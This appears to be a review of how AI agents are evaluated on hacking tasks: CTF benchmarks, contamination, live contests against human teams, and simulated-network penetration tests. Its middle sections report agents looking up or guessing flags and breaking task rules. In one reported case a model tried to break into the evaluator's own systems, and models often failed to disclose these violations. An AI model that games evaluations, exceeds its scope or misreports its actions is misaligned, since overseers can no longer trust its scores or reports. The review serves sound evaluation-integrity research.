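Exposed flags are a problem with the challenge as much as with the agent. If a challenge is meant to test an attack on encryption but the flag is in a readable file, a correct answer is no evidence that the agent can carry out the attack. In a real penetration test, finding a client's password in a public folder would be legitimate, and the tester would report it as a serious weakness.

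Researchers have to check individual runs, because one model may attack a challenge as intended while another finds the flag left exposed. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40.3% had both execution-backed and other solves. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models, so removing badly made challenges would not solve this.

There seems to be no quick way to tell execution-backed solves from unsupported ones. Milner and colleagues tried a simple detector that searched for keywords in the command that first produced the flag. It was almost useless, marking 28.2% of the execution-backed solves as suspicious and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. A command that lists the readable text in a program may be a sensible part of the analysis or may simply print an exposed flag, depending on what happened before it.

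Two of the runs described in detail began with broken challenges. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to analyse, but it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag anyway. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, found the organisers' published solution online and took the flag from it. Both challenges should have been impossible to solve by attacking the target, but the runs counted as successes. A faulty copy of a challenge can therefore raise an agent's score as well as lower it.

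An execution-backed solve shows that an agent could carry out an attack, but not that it worked out the attack itself. An agent could read a write-up and repeat its steps against the target. Under the rules of CTF-ABACUS, this solve would apparently count as execution-backed, because the flag came from the target after an exploit. The same applies to an agent that remembers the method from training. The 17 flags that agents remembered or looked up are therefore a minimum for the number of solves that published solutions influenced.

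### Old challenges and live contests

Lee and colleagues' CTFusion avoids published solutions by running agents in contests that are still in progress. All the agents share one team account, so they don't fill the public scoreboard with extra teams. Software between the agents and the contest keeps a separate record for each agent, so one agent's success doesn't close a challenge to the others, and passes on only the first correct flag for each challenge.

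Lee and colleagues entered five online contests in July and August 2025 with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each run with two scaffolds, D-CIPHER and EnIGMA. They also ran these six combinations on the 180 problems they had kept from NYU CTF Bench. Each combination had up to three attempts per problem, with a limit of about $3 per attempt.

On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old problems and 6.3% of the live ones. Each of the three models did more than twice as well on the old set. Contamination could explain the gap, since write-ups of the old problems had been public for years before developers trained these models, but the live problems may also have been harder.

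Lee and colleagues compared the contests' difficulty using weights from the website CTFtime, which depend on participation, teams' placements and community votes. The average weight was 31.6 for the old contests and 39.6 for the live ones. They consider the two groups broadly comparable, though by this measure the live contests were somewhat harder. Each weight also describes a whole contest, so it doesn't measure whether individual problems suit an agent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination.

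The agents also solved few live challenges. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 176, of which the best combination solved 17 and three of the others solved nine each. The contests couldn't be rerun to see how much of this was luck. The three models were well behind the best available in 2026, so neither 14.4% nor 6.3% shows what current agents can do.

The three models ranked in the same order on both sets of problems, with GPT-4.1 first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet last. This suggests an old benchmark might still be useful for comparing models even if its scores are too high. With only three models, though, two unrelated rankings would match one time in six.

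### Looking up solutions during the test

Lee and colleagues also made a version of D-CIPHER that could search the web. Its success rate on the NYU problems was 24.07%, compared with 12.59% for the original. The description of the experiment implies that both versions ran with all three models. If so, solves rose from 68 to 130 out of 540 combinations of model and problem.

The logs contained 71 cases of solution lookup. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it found and used a write-up. In one run, it found the answers in the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from there. The 71 cases outnumber the 62 additional solves, so lookup could account for the whole improvement. Its exact contribution is unclear because the agent might have solved some of those problems without help.

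The instructions probably increased the amount of lookup. They required the agent to begin with a web search, and the example plan for one category included researching techniques "and solutions". Lee and colleagues defend the initial search by arguing that human players normally start this way. That is a reasonable argument for letting an agent read about a type of flaw, but human players in a live contest can't find a write-up of the challenge they are solving. The 71 cases show what an agent can find when researchers tell it to search, but they don't measure how often it would look for solutions unprompted.

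A review by He and colleagues calls these 71 cases "memorization events" in which agents retrieved flags from training data, and says that removing the cases lowered the success rate by 29%. Neither statement matches the original paper. The agents found the solutions online during the test, which Lee and colleagues explicitly distinguish from contamination. The 29% drop comes from a separate experiment without the web-search tool.

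In that experiment, they told D-CIPHER to rely only on its own reasoning, without using knowledge from training or direct information about the problem. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 14.44% to 9.44%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 12.78% to 10.00%. Together, the models went from 49 solves in 360 to 35, the 29% reduction. Lee and colleagues therefore think that much of D-CIPHER's success on the old problems came from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

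The difference of 14 solves is weak evidence of contamination and could be chance. A model can't switch off what it learned in training, and one that tries to obey the instruction may avoid ordinary security knowledge as well as remembered answers. Giving the same instruction on fresh challenges would be a useful control. If success fell just as much there, the instruction itself would be causing the drop.

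Other audits found far fewer successful lookups. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reported that at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs contained a solve that depended on finding a flag or walkthrough online. GPT-5 was responsible for three of the four cases, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the other. Agents also often tried to guess flags, but CAISI found no successful guesses. The low rate suggests that lookups did little to inflate those Cybench scores. It may rise as agents get better at using the internet, since the only two models that managed a lookup were among the more capable ones.

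*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers attempts to cheat as well as successes. It reports that every model AISI checked sometimes broke the rules of a hacking task or went outside its scope. Common methods were searching for solutions, attacking computers that weren't the target and probing the test software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently do this more often. AISI says it reads the logs by hand before publishing scores and knows of no successful cheating that it missed, though no reviewer could rule that out.

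AISI's most extreme case also involved a broken task, which a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems, but it failed and set off a security alert. Checking that every task is solvable before the agent starts would prevent some of these incidents and improve the scores.

### Remedies

Blocking all internet access stops agents from looking up answers online, but it also removes resources that testers use legitimately. In CAISI's logs, agents installed software, read documentation and used a public database of factorised numbers for cryptography. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise for hacking tests that allows agents to install packages and visit an approved list of websites. That wouldn't necessarily have stopped the agent that found the NYU answers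 in a software package, so researchers should check what their approved sources contain.

In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) instead give the agent a search tool and filter its results. Their benchmark, DeepRed, removes direct references to the flag and known write-ups before the agent sees them. General documentation remains available, but a write-up that the researchers missed may still get through.

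If a challenge is unpublished, an agent cannot look up its particular solution or have memorised it. Live contests are a steady source of such challenges, but another team may not be able to repeat the experiment, which is also true of current Hack The Box machines. A private set of challenges lasts longer if nobody leaks it, but outsiders have to trust the people who hold it.

Generating challenges automatically takes less work. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) describes a generator that covers 50 types of encryption scheme. For each challenge, it picks new settings, such as how far a simple cipher shifts each letter, and encrypts a new random flag. As on picoCTF, changing the flag doesn't stop an agent from reusing the method, so a thousand generated puzzles may test only 50 methods.

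In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents depend on a challenge looking familiar. They took 16 Python challenges from Cybench and InterCode-CTF and made up to 24 versions of each, including the original, all with the same underlying solution. To make the new versions, they renamed variables and functions, added useless code, or ran the code through a program that makes it hard to read.

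Renaming made little difference across the 13 model configurations tested, so the models evidently didn't rely much on recognising names. The success rate was still 88.5% with useless loops added, but fell to 64.0% with several kinds of addition combined and to 28.4% with the program that makes code hard to read. These larger falls don't measure contamination, because the altered code is harder to understand even for someone who has never seen the original. If the flags stayed the same, which seems likely, the falls are some evidence against memorised flags, since a model that knew the flag could have submitted it however the code looked.

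Random names therefore seem to add less protection than random flags, at least for short Python puzzles. However, Honarvar and colleagues deliberately chose challenges that models could already solve, so their results may not apply to harder ones.

The canary strings that Happe and Cito recommend can also help keep a benchmark out of training data, but only if model developers search for them and remove the files that contain them. A player who posts a walkthrough on a personal blog probably won't include the canary, so the solution can still enter training data. Canaries also don't stop an agent from looking up the answer during a test. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers share solutions only on request or make them harder for automated programs to collect. This helps with both problems but doesn't remove write-ups that are already public.

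**Log review** is the only one of these remedies that can show how an agent got a particular flag. CAISI uses several models as reviewers and combines their confidence scores, then has people check the reported cases. It began with reviewers that reported too many cases, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but won't see a case that the reviewers missed. The reviewers became much more reliable when they also received the intended solution, which CTF-ABACUS doesn't use.

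Auditors can't rely on asking the agent how it obtained a flag. In AISI's tests, models didn't reliably report breaking the rules, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the prohibited action. AISI's automatic reviewer also missed some cases, so its counts are minimums.

Researchers also have to decide how a violation affects the score. CAISI recommends stating the rules clearly in the task and marking a run as a failure if the agent breaks them, since otherwise an agent can score higher by ignoring the rules. Publishing the logs, or at least a sample, lets other teams apply a stricter rule later. People have already used published logs from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, to work out how a newly discovered loophole had affected the leaderboard.

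## Agents and human teams in live competitions

Lee and colleagues used live competitions in CTFusion to avoid published solutions. These competitions also show how agents compare with people attempting the same tasks in the same period.

In April 2025, Hack The Box and the research organisation Palisade Research held AI vs Human, an early contest between AI and human teams, with 20 cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the challenges and that the best AI team finished just outside the top 20. Later contests covered more subjects.

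### NeuroGrid

Hack The Box held NeuroGrid in November 2025, with one version for human-only teams and another for AI teams. Both had the same 36 challenges and lasted 72 hours. Hack The Box's March 2026 report on the event, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, counts 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. People oversaw the AI teams' agents, so the contest compared people without AI to people directing AI.

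| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams relative to human teams | Speed of AI teams relative to human teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | Not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Three challenges went unsolved by every AI team, and 0ca, one of the entrants, lists them as two "pwn" challenges and one about blockchain software. The human winners had some statistical advantage, since the best of 958 teams is more likely to be exceptional than the best of 120. The top 5% of the AI field was only six teams, so the ratio of 1.69 depends heavily on a few entrants.

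Hack The Box calculated the solve-rate ratios by dividing the share of AI teams that solved each challenge by the share of human teams that did, then averaging the results. A few AI successes on hard challenges can raise this average a lot. For example, if 50% of AI teams and 25% of human teams solve an easy challenge, while 5% and 1% solve a hard one, the ratios are 2 and 5. Their average is 3.5, but the average AI team has solved only about 2.1 times as many challenges as the average human team.

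The advantage is smaller among teams that solved at least one challenge. AI teams in that group solved 27% of the challenges, 1.7 times the human teams' 16%. Part of the overall gap arises because 517 of the 958 human teams (54%) solved nothing, compared with 33 of the 120 AI teams (28%). This difference probably reflects self-selection, since someone who has connected an agent to the contest has already put in some work, whereas a casual player may try one challenge and leave. The report doesn't describe any check that human-only teams worked without AI. If some of them used it secretly, the reported gap is too small.

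Accounts of the speed results conflict. The 1.4 in the table comes from the median solve times of teams that solved each challenge. However, Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes AI teams as marginally slower on average, and TechIntelPro reports that lower-ranked AI teams were sometimes 12.5% slower because their agents got stuck in loops. All agree that the best AI teams were several times faster than the best human teams. Hack The Box's press release describes this speed advantage as "up to 4.1x more output", which doesn't follow, because the top AI teams solved only 1.69 times as many challenges by the company's own measure.

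CAI, an agent from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, won the AI contest. In *Cybersecurity AI*, its developers Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) argue that Jeopardy-style CTFs have become "a solved game" for well-engineered agents. CAI captured 41 of 45 flags (some challenges had several), which is good evidence that an agent could solve most of a professional-level contest by late 2025. However, the paper wrongly claims that CAI was 20 times faster than human teams. It bases this on a score that CAI reached in 64 minutes and that supposedly took human teams more than 24 hours, but elsewhere it lists the competitor that took 24 hours as 0ca, another AI entrant.

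### The people and computers behind an AI team

The entrant 0ca came fifth with 38 flags. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), the entrant's account of the contest, divides the agents' work into five phases. A free model running on six computers solved eight challenges, and paid models from Google and Anthropic solved ten more. 0ca then worked more interactively with the programming tool Cursor, followed by Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. On the last day, Codex solved two hard and two medium challenges.

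0ca solved no challenges by hand, but chose the models, restarted agents that had stopped and prompted them to try something new when they gave up. An agent working alone would have had to make those decisions itself. To save money, 0ca did not use the strongest models on the hard challenges from the start, and later regretted it. A score like this therefore depends on a person's judgement and budget as well as the agent's ability.

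The number of agents also affects a team's speed. In AI vs Human, Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes. Anthropic says this was partly because several copies were working on different challenges at once. If a person needs one hour per challenge, ten challenges take ten hours. If an agent needs two hours per challenge, ten copies working in parallel can finish all ten in two hours. Contest results would be easier to interpret if organisers published the number of people and agents on each team and the team's costs.

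Human involvement can also lower a score. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied a 24-hour campus contest with 17 challenges written for the event. Participants in the study could ask an AI assistant for help. The researchers also ran four autonomous agents on the same challenges, testing each with three Claude models. The best of the 12 agent-model combinations scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96. Many participants gave the assistant vague instructions or too little context, a problem the autonomous agents avoided by writing their own instructions.

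Second place in that contest is weaker evidence of how agents compare with experts, because 34 of the 41 people in the study were undergraduates and 17 had never played a CTF. The researchers also picked the best of 12 combinations after seeing the results, while each human team had one entry. Even so, the experiment separates autonomous agents from assisted people more clearly than NeuroGrid did. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, note that educators still lack validated ways to keep a competition fair when people and AI may work together.

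### The 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark

Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, which is separate from NeuroGrid, is an annual contest for companies' security teams. Teams in the 2026 edition, Project Nightfall, could register accounts for agents. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, 54 teams had at least one such account, including 17 of the top 25 teams and 16 of the next 75.

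Hack The Box acknowledges that this doesn't show agents made teams better. Strong teams may be more likely to build an agent. The agent accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags, so they can't directly account for most of what the teams achieved. Half of the 93 agent accounts were inactive, and some of the top 25 teams may not have used theirs. But these figures don't count chatbot help when a player submitted the flag from a personal account, so AI's real contribution could have been much larger.

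The median solve came 26.1 hours after the start of the contest in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. About 80% of the fall happened between the first two contests. Because these times count from the start of the event, they also depend on the order in which teams attempted the challenges. A team that begins with the easiest ones will record earlier solves without working any faster.

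The number of teams that solved every challenge rose from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The challenges, the teams and their tools all changed, and Hack The Box says its data can't isolate one cause. Organisers could separate some of these effects by running last year's agents on this year's challenges. If those agents did better than they did last year, the new challenges are probably easier.

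Some press coverage mixes up the two events. ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* includes the 3.2 ratio and the 36-to-32 result without mentioning NeuroGrid, so a reader would assume they came from the 2026 benchmark. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* distinguishes the two events.

### The Dragos industrial contest

CAI also entered a 48-hour contest on industrial systems that the security company Dragos held in October 2025 for more than 1,000 teams. Its developers, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), report in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* that it was in first place between hours seven and eight. They stopped it at 24 hours, when it had solved 32 of the 34 challenges, and it finished sixth. It had as many points when it stopped as the fourth- and fifth-placed teams had after 48 hours.

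More time might not have helped CAI much. One of the two remaining challenges had no solves. The top three human teams solved the other, but CAI had already failed at it, even with human assistance.

The developers also claim a 37% speed advantage over the average of the top five human teams in reaching 10,000 points. That average includes a team that took more than 20 hours but still came second in the contest. CAI took 5.42 hours, about ten minutes less than the fastest human team, which took 5.59 hours.

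People fetched the challenges for CAI, submitted its flags and gave it small hints. CAI also used every official hint as soon as it attempted a challenge, and lost points for doing so. The paper's scores leave out these deductions, so CAI's 800-point lead at hour seven may have been different on the official scoreboard.

Most of the challenges involved examining suspicious files, recorded network traffic and computers' event logs, and four were trivia questions. In one 400-point challenge, the flag was readable text inside a program, and CAI found it with a text search. The result is therefore better evidence of how well CAI investigates attacks than of how well it tests industrial equipment, where a tester has to avoid disrupting a working plant.

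### First-solve times on Hack The Box and picoCTF

When Hack The Box releases a machine, it records how long the fastest player takes to get in and to gain full control. In *The Death of the CTF*, published in full by Security Boulevard, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs analysed these times for 423 machines released between March 2017 and October 2025. The times for full control fell by about 16.5% a year. Release date explained only 12% of the variation in them (on a logarithmic scale), so many recent machines still took longer than older ones.

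Krell also compared machines from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022:

| Difficulty | Median time to full control before | Median time after | Change | Machines after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55 minutes | 29 minutes | −47% | 43 |
| Medium | 106 minutes | 73 minutes | −32% | 47 |
| Hard | 261 minutes | 191 minutes | −27% | 32 |
| Insane | 927 minutes | 303 minutes | −67% | 15 |

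These falls don't show that ChatGPT and its successors sped up the trend. If machines were spread evenly over each period, a steady decline of 16.5% a year would cut times by about 54% between the midpoints of the two periods. Times fell by more than that only on the "Insane" machines, and just 15 of those are from the later period.

Growth in the number of players could also shorten first-solve times, because only the fastest player's time counts. If solve times followed an exponential distribution, doubling the number of players would halve the expected first-solve time even if no one got better. Krell doesn't accept this as a full explanation because he thinks it would affect all difficulty levels equally, and he says times fell more on harder machines. But in his figures, the fall gets smaller from Easy to Hard and is larger only for Insane. He acknowledges that the data don't show whether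 any particular winner used AI.

The change on picoCTF was more sudden. Kearns and colleagues, who work at the university that runs the site, found that the median time to the first solve of a hard challenge ranged from 40 to 340 minutes between 2021 and 2025, then fell to five minutes in 2026. The share of the field that solved hard challenges roughly tripled to more than 18%, and the top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so only their finishing times separated them.

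Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible main cause, though they couldn't see which tools players used for each solve. Easier challenges could explain part of the change, but logs from 2026 also record automated scanning and wrong guesses submitted faster than a person could type. In *The CTF scene is dead*, the experienced player Kabir (2026) argues that open scoreboards are no longer a clean measure of human skill. This also makes them a weaker human baseline for agents, because agents may have produced some of the results credited to humans.

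### New challenges, but still CTF tasks

New challenges rule out memorised solutions, but most contain known types of flaw, so an agent can still reuse familiar methods. Penetration testers also reuse methods in their work, so this is less of a problem than recalling a memorised solution.

Each team normally gets only one result in a live contest, so it is hard to measure how much luck affected that result. AI Range, by contrast, runs each model ten times on a challenge, according to Krell.

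Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that contest players know a solution exists and face no real consequences for mistakes. In their later paper, they recommend replacing Jeopardy contests with attack-defence ones, and describe the adaptive reasoning these require as still uniquely human. None of the five contests in that paper used the attack-defence format, so its results can't show whether people still have that advantage. An attack-defence contest would give agents an opponent, but not a client with a business to run. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared agents with professionals on a university's working network rather than in a contest.

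## Tests on real software flaws and simulated company networks

Most contest challenges are new, but they are still CTF tasks. Some researchers have built tests with features that CTFs usually leave out, such as known flaws in real programs, computers with no flaws, networks in which one break-in leads to the next, and defenders. A test that added only one of these features would leave only one explanation for a lower score, but the more realistic tests also tend to be longer and to have different limits.

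### Known flaws in real software

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 33 tasks. In 22, the target has a basic weakness of the kind taught in security courses, such as a weak password. In the other 11, it runs real software with a CVE from 2014 to 2024. The researchers chose only CVEs with a ready-made exploit in Metasploit, a widely used collection of attack programs, so the agent has to find the right exploit and set it up but doesn't have to write one.

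The agent used GPT-4o and attempted every task twice, once alone and once with a person who gave it one sub-task at a time and could adjust the plan after each report.

| Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with human help | Average minimum number of commands | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 basic | 6 (27%) | 13 (59%) | 8 | 30 |
| 11 CVE | 1 (9%) | 8 (73%) | 13 | 60 |

Without help, the agent succeeded on six of the 22 basic tasks and one of the 11 CVE tasks. The gap may mean that real software is much harder to attack than a practice exercise, but with so few tasks it could easily be chance. With help, the agent did better on the CVE tasks than on the basic ones. That suggests the flaws weren't too hard for GPT-4o, and that its main problem was getting through a longer task without guidance. The step limit probably explains little of the lower success rate on CVE tasks without help, since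 it was more generous for those tasks relative to the number of commands they needed.

These are old results from an old model. He et al. list a later system, xOffense, at 72.72% on AutoPenBench. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which compares several later results on the benchmark, warns that they are not strictly comparable, because the papers allow different amounts of human help and some report complete solves while others report partial completion or the best of five attempts. The xOffense figure, for example, could mean 24 of all 33 tasks or eight of the 11 CVE tasks.

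*CVE-Bench* (2025) has 40 CVEs in web software, all with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. Peng and colleagues point out that benchmarks of this type measure whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw, not whether it can carry out a whole attack. *PenForge* (2026) describes an agent that succeeded in 20.5% of single attempts on CVE-Bench, compared with 8.0% for the best older agent tested. PenForge's agent exploited 12 of the 40 targets (30%) at least once in five attempts.

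Contamination is less of a problem with CVEs than with CTF challenges. A tester who knows a published exploit for a client's software is expected to use it, so an agent that remembers one is doing part of the job. The score would be misleading only if the agent had memorised details of the benchmark itself, such as the flag's location.

### Computers without flaws, and firewalls

CTF players know that their target has a flaw. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "presumption of guilt" and removes it in some of its tests. It begins with single computers that each have one CVE, then places such computers among others, some of them fully patched. In the chained tests, the agent can reach some computers only by going through others. In the defended tests, a web application firewall (WAF) protects the vulnerable website by blocking requests that look like attacks.

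The agents had five attempts at each challenge. The table gives the scores of three of the seven models.

| Setting | Challenges | Step limit | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One computer | 17 | 80 | 41% | 29% | 29% |
| Several computers | 7 | 150 | 26% | 21% | 16% |
| Chained computers | 5 | 150 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| Behind a WAF | 3 | 150 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

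The scores for challenges with several computers and for chains must include partial credit, because 26% of seven challenges and 27% of five aren't whole numbers. Liu and colleagues say that agents often got through only the first part of a chain. The share of complete attacks was therefore probably lower than the scores in the table.

The second row differs from the first by little more than one added feature, since the vulnerable computers are set up the same way. However, the agent has to divide its 150 steps between several computers, so it may have fewer for each one than the 80 it had in the first row, which could explain some of the drop.

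Several models could exploit a certain CVE on a single computer, but none could do so in a network called BN_4. Every computer in a "BN" network has a flaw by the paper's own definition, so this example doesn't support Liu and colleagues' explanation that computers without flaws caused the failure. Other vulnerable computers may have distracted the agents, or the agents may have run out of steps.

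The ranking of the models is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, with a total of 0.241, and give GPT-5-mini 0.185. But GPT-5-mini's four scores add up to 0.244 under their published weights, which would put it slightly ahead. Either one of those scores or the total must be wrong.

The scaffold mattered most in the chained tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers' own PACEagent scored 27% on chains, 20 percentage points more than the CAI agent's roughly 7%. On unchained groups of computers, PACEagent scored only five points more.

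No model got past a web application firewall (WAF). Liu and colleagues used the latest stable versions of three widely used firewalls, none of which had a publicly known flaw, so an agent had to discover a new way around them. That is much harder than exploiting a known CVE, and many human testers would also fail. These failures don't show how agents would do against an outdated or badly configured firewall, and they are little evidence of how agents would do in the many web tests where the client turns the firewall off for the testers.

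*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a later run of PACEbench, published in February, in which agents again failed every firewall task. It calls bypassing such defences "beyond current state-of-the-art", but developers have released stronger models since. Results differed from the original run on one single-computer task, CVE-2021-41773. Liu and colleagues give this flaw as an example of one that people found difficult but agents could exploit, whereas nearly all the models in the later run failed, even with detailed guidance. The result for a single CVE can evidently depend a lot on the models and the set-up.

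### The arithmetic of chains

If an attack has five steps and an agent has an independent 80% chance of completing each one, its chance of completing all five is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%.

If the agent can try each step twice, and the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, its chance of completing a step rises to 96% and its chance of completing the attack rises to 82%. If it instead has one try at each step but two separate five-step routes to the same goal, the chance that at least one route works is 55%. Company networks often have many routes, so the simple calculation can be far too pessimistic.

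However, a second attempt is often less likely to work than the first. If each of PenForge's attempts had an independent 20.5% chance of success, the agent would have exploited about 68% of the targets at least once in five attempts, but it exploited only 30%. A 20.5% success rate over 200 attempts is 41 successes, all on the same 12 targets. The agent failed all five times on each of the other 28. Retries help when an agent fails by bad luck, but do little when it lacks the necessary knowledge or tools.

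The steps may also depend on one another. Suppose an agent can attack Linux but not Windows, and researchers test it on ten networks, eight all Linux and two all Windows. If they test the five steps separately, the agent scores 80% on each. It also completes 80% of the full attacks, because all its failures are on the same two networks. Dependence can also lower the success rate. An agent may pass every step when the researchers give it the password it needs, but lose that password during a full attack and do worse than 33%.

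A better method is to measure each stage only on the attacks that got that far. Gioacchini and colleagues did this for AutoPenBench's 11 CVE tasks. Their percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Stage completed | Agent alone | With human help |
|---|---|---|
| Found the target | 11 | 11 |
| Identified the vulnerable service | 6 | 11 |
| Found the right exploit | 5 | 11 |
| Ran the exploit successfully | 2 | 9 |
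| Read the flag | 1 | 9 |
| Submitted the flag | 1 | 8 |

The agent's success rates at the six stages were 100%, 55%, 83%, 40%, 50% and 100%. They multiply to 9%, its overall success rate, and no assumption of independence is necessary because each rate counts only the attacks that passed the previous stage. (The paper's text says that the agent failed to set up the exploit correctly 40% of the time, but the results fit only if it succeeded 40% of the time.)

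The agent failed on five targets at the second stage, mostly because it relied on a scanner's description of the service instead of checking the website to see which application was running. It failed on another three because it couldn't get the exploit to work. With human help, it got through the first three stages every time but still failed three times after that, once because it reached the step limit.

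### GOAD and other networks of several computers

Happe and Cito's *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) presents Cochise, an agent that carries out assumed-breach tests on GOAD's five Windows servers. Deng and colleagues later ran Cochise on GOAD with four models. It took over one server with GPT-4o and two with each of the newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4).

Deng and colleagues also ran Cochise and four general agents on XBOW's 104 web challenges and on 13 machines from Hack The Box and VulnHub. They then built their own agent, PentestGPT v2, and compared it with the four general agents on newer models. The table shows results with GPT-5 for the first comparison and with GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode for the second.

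| Agent | XBOW, GPT-5 | XBOW, GPT-5.2 | Machines (of 13), GPT-5 | Machines (of 13), GPT-5.2 | GOAD servers (of 5), GPT-5 | GOAD servers (of 5), GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 42% | 53% | 7 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| AutoPT | 40% | 50% | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| PentestAgent | 49% | 61% | 7 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| VulnBot | 45% | 56% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Cochise | 43% | Not tested | 4 | Not tested | 2 | Not tested |
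| PentestGPT v2 | Not tested | 85% | Not tested | 12 | Not tested | 4 |

With GPT-5, agents' CTF scores were a poor guide to their success on GOAD. Cochise took over the fewest CTF machines but the most GOAD servers, because it has built-in tools for attacking Active Directory. The four general-purpose agents each took over one server, so their GOAD results didn't distinguish them.

With GPT-5.2, the XBOW and GOAD results agree much better. Agents with higher XBOW scores took over at least as many GOAD servers as those with lower scores. CTF challenges may therefore be useful for comparing general agents, even though their scores understate a specialist's ability. But this evidence comes from only five agents on a single network, and the best agent is the researchers' own.

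The web challenges predicted the agents' ranking on GOAD better than their scores there. PentestAgent solved 61% of the web challenges but took over only 40% of the GOAD servers. PentestGPT v2 solved 85% of the challenges and took over four of the five servers, but the one it missed was the network's main domain controller, the most valuable target. It identified an attack that would have worked but ran out of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) before it could carry it out. A larger token budget might have changed that result without any improvement in skill.

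Deng and colleagues built up PentestGPT v2 one component at a time, using GPT-5.2:

| Version | XBOW | Machines (of 13) | GOAD servers (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With a planner that estimates difficulty | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With an external memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools added 14 percentage points on the web challenges and nothing on GOAD, though a network of five servers is too small to show small gains. A developer who tested only on CTFs would have considered the tools a major improvement. On a network, planning and memory seem to matter more than better tools.

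The logs of 200 failed runs support this explanation. Deng and colleagues classified the failures as gaps in tools or knowledge, which engineering can fix, or as problems with planning and memory. Gaps in tools or knowledge caused 68% of the failures on XBOW, while problems with planning and memory caused 79% of those on GOAD. Some agents kept pursuing an attack that wasn't working, and others kept collecting information without using it.

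PentestGPT v2 may owe part of its lead over Cochise to newer models. Even the basic agent took over two servers with GPT-5.2, as many as Cochise had with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues left Cochise out of the second comparison because its specialisation made the comparison uneven, so we don't know how many servers it would have taken over with GPT-5.2.

GOAD runs also take much longer and cost much more. The median run of PentestGPT v2 took about three minutes and cost $0.18 on a web challenge, compared with about three hours and $28.50 on GOAD. Researchers can run more than 150 web challenges for the price of one GOAD run, which helps explain why most benchmarks consist of short tasks.

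Singer and colleagues use a system called Incalmo to study multistage attacks. According to He and colleagues, a language model plans the attack and specialised agents carry it out. This division could keep a good plan from failing because the model got one command wrong. But success on a simulated network then depends on the agents as well as the model, so it isn't comparable with a CTF score for the same model working alone.

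### CAIBench's "cyber ranges"

A cyber range is a simulated network built for attack and defence exercises. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested four models on Jeopardy challenges and on tasks they call cyber ranges. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops two of the models, alias0 and alias1.

| Model | Basic Jeopardy challenges | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
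|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 46% | 50% |
| alias1 | 67% | 31% | 50% |
| alias0 | 67% | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 28% | 60% |

All four models did better on the ranges than on Cybench, but the ranges are better evidence about whole-machine CTFs than about attacks on a network. Although they are described as networks of several computers, the ten on the task list are mostly single practice machines, four of them from VulnHub, and one centres on analysing recorded network traffic. The higher scores therefore don't show that agents find a company network easier than a set of puzzles.

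The models also used a simpler scaffold for the Jeopardy challenges than for the ranges, and the notation in the results suggests they had twice as many turns on the ranges. The better range scores may therefore come from easier tasks, a better scaffold or more turns.

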